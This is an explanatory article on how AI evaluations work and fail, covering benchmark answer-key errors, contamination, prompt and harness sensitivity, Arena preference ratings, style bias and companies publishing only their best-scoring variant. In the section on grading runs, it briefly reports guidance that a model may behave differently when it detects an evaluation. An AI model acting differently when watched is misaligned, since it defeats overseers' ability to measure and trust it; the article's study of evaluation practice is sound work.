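# Types of AI evaluation and how each one fails, including saturation and contamination

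## What is an AI evaluation, and what does a score mean?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks under stated conditions and grading the results. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks (each called an item) with a stated scoring method. Developers use benchmarks to see whether a change to a model helped, and they publish scores when they release a new model. Governments and independent groups also run benchmarks, partly to check the developers' figures. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), the comparison of leading models has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where the companies choose which results to highlight.

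Some evaluations don't work this way. In red-team testing, people try to get past a model's safeguards, and a human uplift study measures how much more a model helps someone than an internet search would. But most of the scores that developers publish and readers compare come from five types of evaluation.

| Instrument | What the model does | Who or what grades it | Most typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
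| Exam-style benchmark | Answers fixed questions, often multiple-choice | A program with an answer key | The right answer comes from memory or from clues in the options |
| Preference rating | Answers a person's request alongside a rival model | The person, who picks the better answer | A pleasing style beats correct content |
| Scoring by a judge model | Writes an open-ended answer | Another language model, usually with written criteria | The judge model has biases, including one towards its own answers |
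| Agentic task suite | Carries out a job over many steps, with tools such as a terminal or a browser | Mostly automatic tests of the result | The tests pass bad work or fail good work |
| Interactive environment | Acts turn by turn in a game, a simulated world or a conversation with a simulated user | The rules of the environment, or its state at the end | The score shifts with the behaviour of the simulated user or world |

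The types of evaluation overlap. For example, a judge model may grade short factual answers in an exam, and some agentic task suites include a simulated customer.

### From one item to a leaderboard

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers, one of which the question's writer marked as right. If the writer marked the wrong one, or worded the question so that two answers are defensible, a model that knows the subject can lose the point while a weaker model gains it. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article on research into faulty questions, flawed benchmarks promote weaker models, penalise better ones and lead developers to put money into the wrong system. A sound question can also become unreliable later through contamination, which happens when the question enters a model's training data and the model can answer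 from memory.

The evaluator then wraps the question in a prompt. GPQA Diamond's creators released code for this, but most evaluators write their own. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four widely used versions. Two include an instruction to think step by step. The default temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's word choices, is 0 in one version, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single version vary about as much.

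The harness is the software around the prompt that gives the model its tools, limits its time and tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and controls whether it can retry. It has little effect on scores for multiple-choice questions but a large effect on scores for agents, which are models that act over many steps. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15%. Problems with the computers the agent works on can also disrupt a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini because of such problems.

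Next the model produces its output, or the evaluator receives something that looks like it. Many companies host the same open models, and Epoch AI sent GPQA Diamond to several of them. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. Some turned requests away because of rate limits, and the experiment counted those as wrong answers. One host never received the correct setting for how long the model should reason, so all three settings gave the same performance. Epoch AI considers such faults the biggest source of evaluation errors, above all for new models, which are exactly the ones that everybody wants to test quickly. The model may also react to the test itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guidance for outside testers, warns that a model's behaviour may shift when the input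 contains signs of an evaluation, even if the model writes nothing about having noticed them. (The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

The grader then scores the answer. For GPQA Diamond, the grader is usually a few lines of code that search the reply for a letter from A to D. A model that names the correct substance but leaves out the letter may get no credit. Other benchmarks run test programs on the model's code or use a judge model to grade its answer. The choice of judge model can change the score noticeably.

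Evaluators combine marks into a score in different ways. Suppose a model solves an item in half of its attempts. Its mean score over many attempts is 50%, but under pass@4, which gives credit if any of four attempts succeeds, its expected score is about 94%. The mean measures how reliable the model is, while pass@4 measures what it can do with several tries and someone to pick out the good one.

Finally, the average goes onto a leaderboard next to averages from other people's chains. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to test settings but could not say which ones, because published scores often omit the prompt and the temperature. A table with both figures would show a ten-point difference between two scores for the same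 model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, says that readers compare each number to the last one, though the two often come from fundamentally different conditions.

Testing every model under identical conditions would not quite solve the problem, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities. The International Network advises evaluators always to grade every model the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most each model can do. In 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

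### Precision

A score can be precise without measuring the right thing. It is precise if another set of similar items would give about the same number. Using ten times as many items would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't affect whether the score measures the right thing.

Statistics has a standard answer to the question of precision, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies it to language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that somebody could have asked. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool, and the standard error (SE) measures how far such an estimate typically strays. For items that are simply right or wrong,

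SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items. Take a model that gets 80% on 500 items. Then p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, which makes a margin of about 3.5 points: the score is compatible with anything from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving that margin would take 2,000 items. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, a score of 80% carries a margin of about 5.6 points.

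The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large.

Most readers care more about which of two models is better than about a single score. If both models get about 80% on 500 items and their scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points. When both models have answered the same items, it is better to subtract their scores item by item and compute the standard error of those differences. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores, the margin falls to about 3.5 points, so a two-point lead still doesn't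 establish which model is better.

Evaluators can also reduce the standard error by asking the model each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

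These margins account only for random sampling error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's missing ten points were far outside Epoch AI's margin of 3, and no formula based on the number of items would have predicted them. A narrow margin also doesn't help much if the items are too easy or too hard for the models being tested. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor because it can separate models only within a certain range of ability. A benchmark is saturated once the best models get nearly everything right.

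### Validity

It is harder to determine whether a score measures the right thing, because an ability such as mathematical reasoning usually can't be measured directly, the way height can. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest review of how benchmark makers deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those papers, accepted 445 benchmarks and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

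The questions followed the steps from choosing a phenomenon to measure, to setting a task, to scoring it with a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. At each step, something other than the phenomenon can start to affect the score. A model may fail a GSM8K problem because it misread the story or made an arithmetic mistake, and neither is quite a failure of reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful when people take it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

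Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, because specialists disagree about ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For 12.3%, all the items came from easily available datasets, which can skew a test in ways that are easy to miss. The American competition exam AIME, for example, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53.4% came with evidence that they were valid.

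The percentages are approximate. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Weak evidence could also count, such as an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better, so 53.4% may be too high. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't show whether those are any better.

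Convenience may be part of the explanation. More than four fifths of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, which is cheap and consistent. The International Network warns that automatic grading creates pressure to test what a machine can easily score instead of what the evaluator wanted to know.

Benchmark scores can provide evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Scores on benchmarks meant to measure the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). If four mathematics benchmarks rank the same models in four different orders, at least some of them are measuring something besides mathematics.

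### Why flawed benchmarks have still driven progress

Despite all this, decades of competition over benchmark scores mostly didn't lead the field astray. In Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on the subject, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test data locked away. Instead, they put it on the internet and competed over the same items for years. Yet ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, was at the centre of the deep learning revolution that began in 2012, and the methods that won on it really were better.

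In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt explains that this is because models keep their ranking from one dataset to another, even though their scores change. A harder test may lower every model's score, but if the scores fall by about the same amount, the best model still ranks first. To make progress, researchers only needed to know which of two methods was better.

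Image recognition provides good evidence for this. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on ImageNet and by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10. But models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, and their lead was larger. *ImageNot* (2024) trained the main models of the ImageNet years from scratch on a dataset of noisy web images, designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible while matching its size. The ranking stayed the same.

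Hardt's argument justifies benchmarks only for comparing methods. A stable ranking helps a researcher choose between two methods, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often the better one will be wrong on its own patients. That depends on the absolute score, which doesn't carry over. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo traces much of the disagreement about benchmarks to the difference between these two uses. Machine-learning researchers defend benchmarks as a guide to progress, while policy researchers object to treating them as proof that a system is fit for use, and Koyejo thinks both are right.

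Even the ranking is less reliable for language models. The ImageNet competitors all trained on the same data, but language model developers use large collections of web text that outsiders can't inspect, so one model may score higher only because it saw more material like the test. Many popular benchmarks also combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and Hardt notes that adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

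*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) measured how unequal preparation affects the rankings of 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. Under ordinary testing, the benchmarks ranked the models very differently, even when they covered similar tasks and even among models from the same family. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on material relevant to each task before testing it, and the rankings came into agreement. The benchmarks therefore shared a common signal that differences in preparation had hidden. However, the new ranking describes models after that extra training, and most users use models without it.

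## What do exam-style benchmarks measure, and where do they mislead?

An exam-style benchmark measures how often a model's answers to closed questions match an answer key. MMLU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are the best-known examples.

### How the exams work

MMLU, released in 2020, covers 57 subjects. Some of its questions come from human exams such as the US medical licensing test. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, the best model in the original paper, scored about 44%.

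GPQA followed in 2023. Rein and colleagues asked people who had doctorates or were working towards them to write questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a search engine wouldn't easily answer. The Diamond set contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, even with web access. GPT-4 scored about 39%.

By January 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives this as the reason that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a harder test. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes the process. Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. A question went forward only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter.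 Human review and a later clean-up reduced these to 2,500 public questions. The makers also keep a private set to check whether models' scores on the public questions are inflated.

Only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. The rest need a short exact answer, which a model may phrase in several ways, so a judge model compares the reply with the reference answer.

Leading models have little room left to improve on the two older exams, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected published scores in August 2026 and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 94.1% on GPQA Diamond. It lists no MMLU score for any of its four leading models. Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model, scored 90.6% on MMLU, which would have put it among the leaders in early 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam with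 tools, it scored 11.2%, against 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, is also close to saturation. Claude Opus 5 reached 91.6% on it, and VentureBeat reported that one closely watched index had dropped the benchmark.

### Wrong answers in the key

Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and released them as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others were unclear or had more than one right answer.

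Such errors put a limit on the score that even a perfect model could get. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's true accuracy, and m how often it happens to give the wrong answer that the key contains. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%. At that error rate, about ten of its correct answers on GPQA Diamond would be marked wrong.

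If 5% of the answers in an exam's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Those five points hardly matter for a weak model, but they account for most of the six points lost by a model that scores 94%, whose true accuracy is about 99%. The ceiling is higher if the faulty questions are ambiguous. With two defensible options for each, a flawless model would match the key about half the time, and the ceiling would be 97.5%. A score well above the ceiling is suspicious, because the model must have matched wrong answers in the key, either by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by having seen the answers.

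The error rate in Humanity's Last Exam seems to be much higher than 5%, at least in some subjects. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. Its researchers checked the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with Crow, their literature-search agent, and with independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse later published a set of 149 validated questions.

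One question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. The auditors objected that it is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't always mean the answer is wrong, and the makers pointed out that it is common in other difficult benchmarks. But even the lower figure is nearly three times the estimated error rate for MMLU.

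The way the makers selected questions probably explains much of this. A question with a wrong key almost always passes a filter for questions that models fail, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500 questions, had a wrong key. If nearly all of them passed, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that went on to human review. The reviewers then had to catch them, but they didn't have to verify an author's full reasoning if it would take more than five minutes.

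*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later checked the whole exam, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several leading models, and a final decision by in-house experts. It accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, mostly because settling them would have taken specialist knowledge or further sources. Some repairs changed only the question writer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the 668 don't include every question that already had a correct answer.

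Errors in the answer key were often subtle. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. Test-takers had to give the fraction of drafted tokens that is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The answer in the key was "less than 1", because graphics chips produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. But the fraction is exactly 1 by the definition of the algorithm, so a model that understood the method would answer 1 and be marked wrong.

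Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only items before and after the repairs. On items where they had changed the question or answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. On the full set, scores rose by 8 to 12 points. The ratio of the two gains implies that about a quarter of the items had a changed question or answer.

The corrections call for some caution because the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and they used models' answers as evidence when deciding which items were faulty. That could bias the corrections towards what models already say, though human experts made the final decisions. But the repairs didn't change the ranking of the seven models in the results table, only the gaps between them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 7 points before the repairs and by 5 afterwards.

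### From 8% to 74.2%

The best model in the original Humanity's Last Exam paper, published in early 2025, scored 8% on the benchmark. In July 2025, xAI announced a score of 44.4% for Grok 4, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Opus 5 had scored 64.7% with tools by August 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

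The first and last of these figures come from different kinds of test. The 8% came from models that had only the question, whereas a model with tools can search the web or run calculations. Scores without tools have risen less. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 text-only questions, and the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard in late 2026 was 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. So on roughly equal terms, scores rose from 8% to about 55% in less than two years, which is still very fast. The exam's makers tried to remove questions that a model could answer just by searching, but the exam has been public since its release, and a model with web access may find discussions of the questions.

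Faulty answer keys hardly mattered when models scored 8%, because models were failing the sound questions too, but at 74.2% they may account for most of the marks models still lose. If about a quarter of the items are faulty, as the results of Zhai and colleagues imply, a model that answered every sound question correctly and failed every faulty one would score about 75%. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because models sometimes gave the official answer to the faulty questions even before the repairs.

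The makers had anticipated the problem. Over the past year they have maintained HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting with help from outside experts. They have also replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from their reserve. Scale Labs says researchers can move to it once leading models "hit the noise ceiling" of the original.

HLE-Diamond, a fixed set of 1,000 questions from the same makers, seems to serve the same purpose. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities and split the set equally between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis now includes it in its index and tests models on it without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% when the company announced that version of the index in October 2026.

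Scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a score of 68%, the margin of error is about 2.9 points with 1,000 questions, compared with 1.8 points with 2,500. The loss of precision is worthwhile if the cleaning removed even a modest share of the faulty answer keys. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, because the questions differ and Artificial Analysis includes 272 image questions in HLE-Diamond where it previously used only text. A model that can't process images has to answer those questions from the text alone.

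### Choosing an answer without reading the question

Even when the answer key has no errors, the options in a multiple-choice question can give the answer away. In TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out, because the wrong answers tended to resemble each other.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) investigated how widespread such clues are by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option from the options alone, without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training data where there was any, and otherwise on half of the test, then measured its accuracy on items it hadn't seen.

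| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA, an expanded GPQA | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 51% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten to make guessing harder, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write the additional wrong answers. Guessing did become harder, but the options became easier to tell apart. Assuming the small model guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right answer, it recognised about 19% of the answers in MMLU and 34% in MMLU-Pro. Text written by a model apparently differs from text written by an examiner in ways that another model can learn.

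These results show that a model can score high on such a test with much less knowledge than the questions seem to require. They don't prove that leading models get their scores by exploiting the answer options, since a model that sees the question may simply answer it. Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to exploit the options, and without that training it got only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

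They propose answer matching as an alternative. The model gets the question without the options and writes an answer in its own words. A second model, the grader, receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. The grader doesn't have to know whether the reference is right, so its job is much easier than judging an answer without one.

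They first tested this on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where a program can reliably check free-form answers. They measured each grading method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Multiple-choice grading scored only 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model being tested couldn't solve without the options. DeepSeek v3, a large model, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer. With one, it scored 0.98, and even a very small model scored 0.97.

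Science questions answered in words needed human graders. Chandak and colleagues graded 800 replies by hand for each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models used to match replies to reference answers agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Matching also cost no more than multiple choice. Models given options tend to work out an answer first and then, if it isn't listed, start again or check the options one by one, which makes their replies long.

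The researchers had to drop more than half of the original questions, though, because those questions only made sense with their answer options or had several correct answers. The remainder leaned towards science and mathematics. The researchers didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague reply or by listing several answers, and they suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside as a safeguard. If the reference answer is wrong, matching reproduces the error. Humanity's Last Exam grades its short answers this way, and this didn't prevent the error in its oganesson question.

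### Prompt wording and answer format

When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the GPQA Diamond questions that still made sense without them, accuracy fell by over 20% across models, and the best model they tested got 60%. Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop. A chemist who calculates a value that isn't among the options knows to look for a mistake, and options also indicate how precise an answer should be. Multiple choice tests whether a model can recognise a correct answer, but most people who ask a chatbot a question need it to produce one.

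The ranking changed too. Some small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, while several open models that had done well on multiple choice fell. The researchers suggest that companies tune commercial models for conversation, which is closer to the free-form test.

By comparison, rewording the prompt has a small effect. In Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, different prompts and temperatures moved the score by only about six points. This result covers one model on one exam, but it suggests that a reader comparing two scores should check whether the models had answer options and tools before comparing the prompts' wording.

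Changing a test's format can change which problems get credit while barely changing the total score. On the MATH problems, Chandak and colleagues also showed a model one option at a time and asked whether each was correct, giving credit only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. The model scored about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. Yet agreement with the checking program on individual problems was only 0.43. The two methods gave credit for different problems, and the errors happened to cancel out.

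An average can also hide how easily a model fails when a question changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four closely related tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Much of that gap is expected from chance alone, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance each will all succeed only 89% of the time. The related prompts also differ in more than wording, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the result is better evidence of how reliable the models are than of how sensitive they are to phrasing. The lower number is more useful to someone who plans to run a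 model thousands of times on similar inputs.

### Why exams remain useful, and what they leave out

Exams are cheap to run because they need no human graders. A developer can run one after every change to a model, and a rival or a university can repeat the run with the same questions and answer key. The grading is objective in the sense that somebody fixed the right answers before the model replied, so a charming style earns no credit. Public questions and answers also make an exam easier to audit than most other kinds of evaluation. FutureHouse could find the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because the makers had published them, and others could then repair them. The repairs left the ranking of models unchanged, which suggests that a flawed key may do little harm when the aim is to decide which of two models knows more science.

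Every exam question needs a short answer that is clearly right or wrong, which excludes most of what people do with knowledge, such as summarising a report, designing an experiment, or noticing that a client has posed the wrong problem. Scale Labs says that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

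Most exams also score both wrong answers and blanks as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Humanity's Last Exam instead requires each model to state its confidence, and the leaderboard reports a calibration error, which is roughly the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Faulty answer keys also inflate this error. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 after Zhai and colleagues repaired the questions.

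The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone. In late 2026 the first-place model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, while the second-place model had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20. Someone who can't check every answer might be better off with the second-place model.

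## What does a preference rating measure?

A preference rating measures how often people choose one model's answer over another's. It needs no answer key, so it can cover requests with no single correct answer, such as a letter to a landlord. The best-known ratings come from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The site was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026.

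### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types any request and sees two answers side by side, without the names of the models that wrote them. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that met weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking players by the results of their matches. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the chance that model a beats model b depends only on the gap between their ratings:

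P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb)/400))

Preference ratings use the same scale as Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two models' ratings has to be large before the better model wins most of the time.

| Gap in rating | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 20 points | 53% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

A program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The ratings can compare two models even if no voter has compared them directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, then A is 100 points above B and 200 above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. The accuracy of that prediction depends on whether one number can describe a model's strength against every opponent and for every voter.

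Only the differences between ratings have meaning, so somebody has to fix one point on the scale. Arena set the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. If every model on the site improved by the same amount overnight, no rating would change.

The leading models are now very close together. In May 2026 only 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth, according to Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. By the formula above, the first would beat the fiftieth in 57% of votes. (The paper gives 53%, because its conversion table uses the constant e, about 2.72, where the Elo scale uses 10.)

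Gaps this small take many votes to measure. When a model faces opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its rating is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. About 1,200 votes give a standard error of 10. If two models each have that many, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is about 28 points, so a 20-point lead could easily be due to chance.

### Style and length

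Voters often can't check the answers they are comparing. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact usually doesn't know, and has to judge the answers by visible features such as length, layout and how confident they sound. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which preference votes rewarded answers that seemed helpful and did much less to penalise factual errors or dishonesty.

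Their own analysis of 135,634 Arena votes from mid-2025 shows that some voters will pick a winner with almost no basis for choosing. More than 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", to which most models reply almost identically. Voters still chose a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset.

Arena's researchers introduced a correction called style control in August 2024. It adds a term to the formula for the difference in style between the two answers:

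P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Ra − Rb + S)/400))

S is the number of rating points that a's style adds compared with b's. The program calculates it from the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and estimates the weight of each from the votes. Suppose a model wins 57% of its votes against a rival, which would normally put it 50 points ahead. If its answers are usually longer, and the extra length accounts for 30 of those points, its rating with style control is only 20 points higher than the rival's.

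Length mattered far more than formatting. The correction lowered the rankings of GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that wrote long, tidy answers, and raised those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

Style control adjusts only for the features that the program counts, so flattery, emoji and a confident tone can still win votes. Style control may also remove some credit that a model has earned, because more thorough answers tend to be longer, and the votes alone don't show how much voters valued the extra content and how much they just liked the length. Replacing the voters with a judge model wouldn't avoid the problem, since judge models also tend to rate longer answers higher.

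### Testing many versions and publishing one

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on Arena. Voters had seen an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in a single month before the launch. The paper combined several sources of data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 companies and research groups between January 2024 and April 2025.

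A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best rating gains from luck, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose it submits ten copies of one model under ten names, each with a true rating of 1,300 and a measured rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best copy will be rated about 1,315. With 27 copies, the gain is about 20 points.

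A 15-point difference in rating changes a win rate by only two percentage points. But when 50 models are within 50 points of each other, gaining 15 points can move a model up by about 15 places.

Singh and colleagues made the same argument using a simulation and real submissions to Arena, and they made several other accusations. Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

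| Charge by Singh and colleagues | Reply by LMArena |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy lets a few favoured companies test many private variants and withhold the scores | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. Cohere tested nine in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| Choosing the best of many variants can raise a score by 100 points or more | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive |
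| Identical copies of a model can get substantially different scores | The scores were 1,069 and 1,054, and their margins of error overlap |
| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9% | Open models make up 40.9% once Llama, Gemma and similar models count as open. The site shows the best models more often to give users a better experience |
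| Training on Arena data can improve performance by up to 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 prompts with a judge model and no human votes |
| Arena silently removed 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired | Arena will mark retired models explicitly |

The dispute over the 100 points is about what the spread of scores in the simulation represents. Singh and colleagues drew scores at random from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and recorded how the highest score grew with the number of draws. A gain of 100 points from 50 draws requires a standard deviation of about 44 points. With 3,000 votes, random error alone has a standard deviation of about 6 points. That would make the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants look about 14 points better than it is, which is close to LMArena's own figure of 11.

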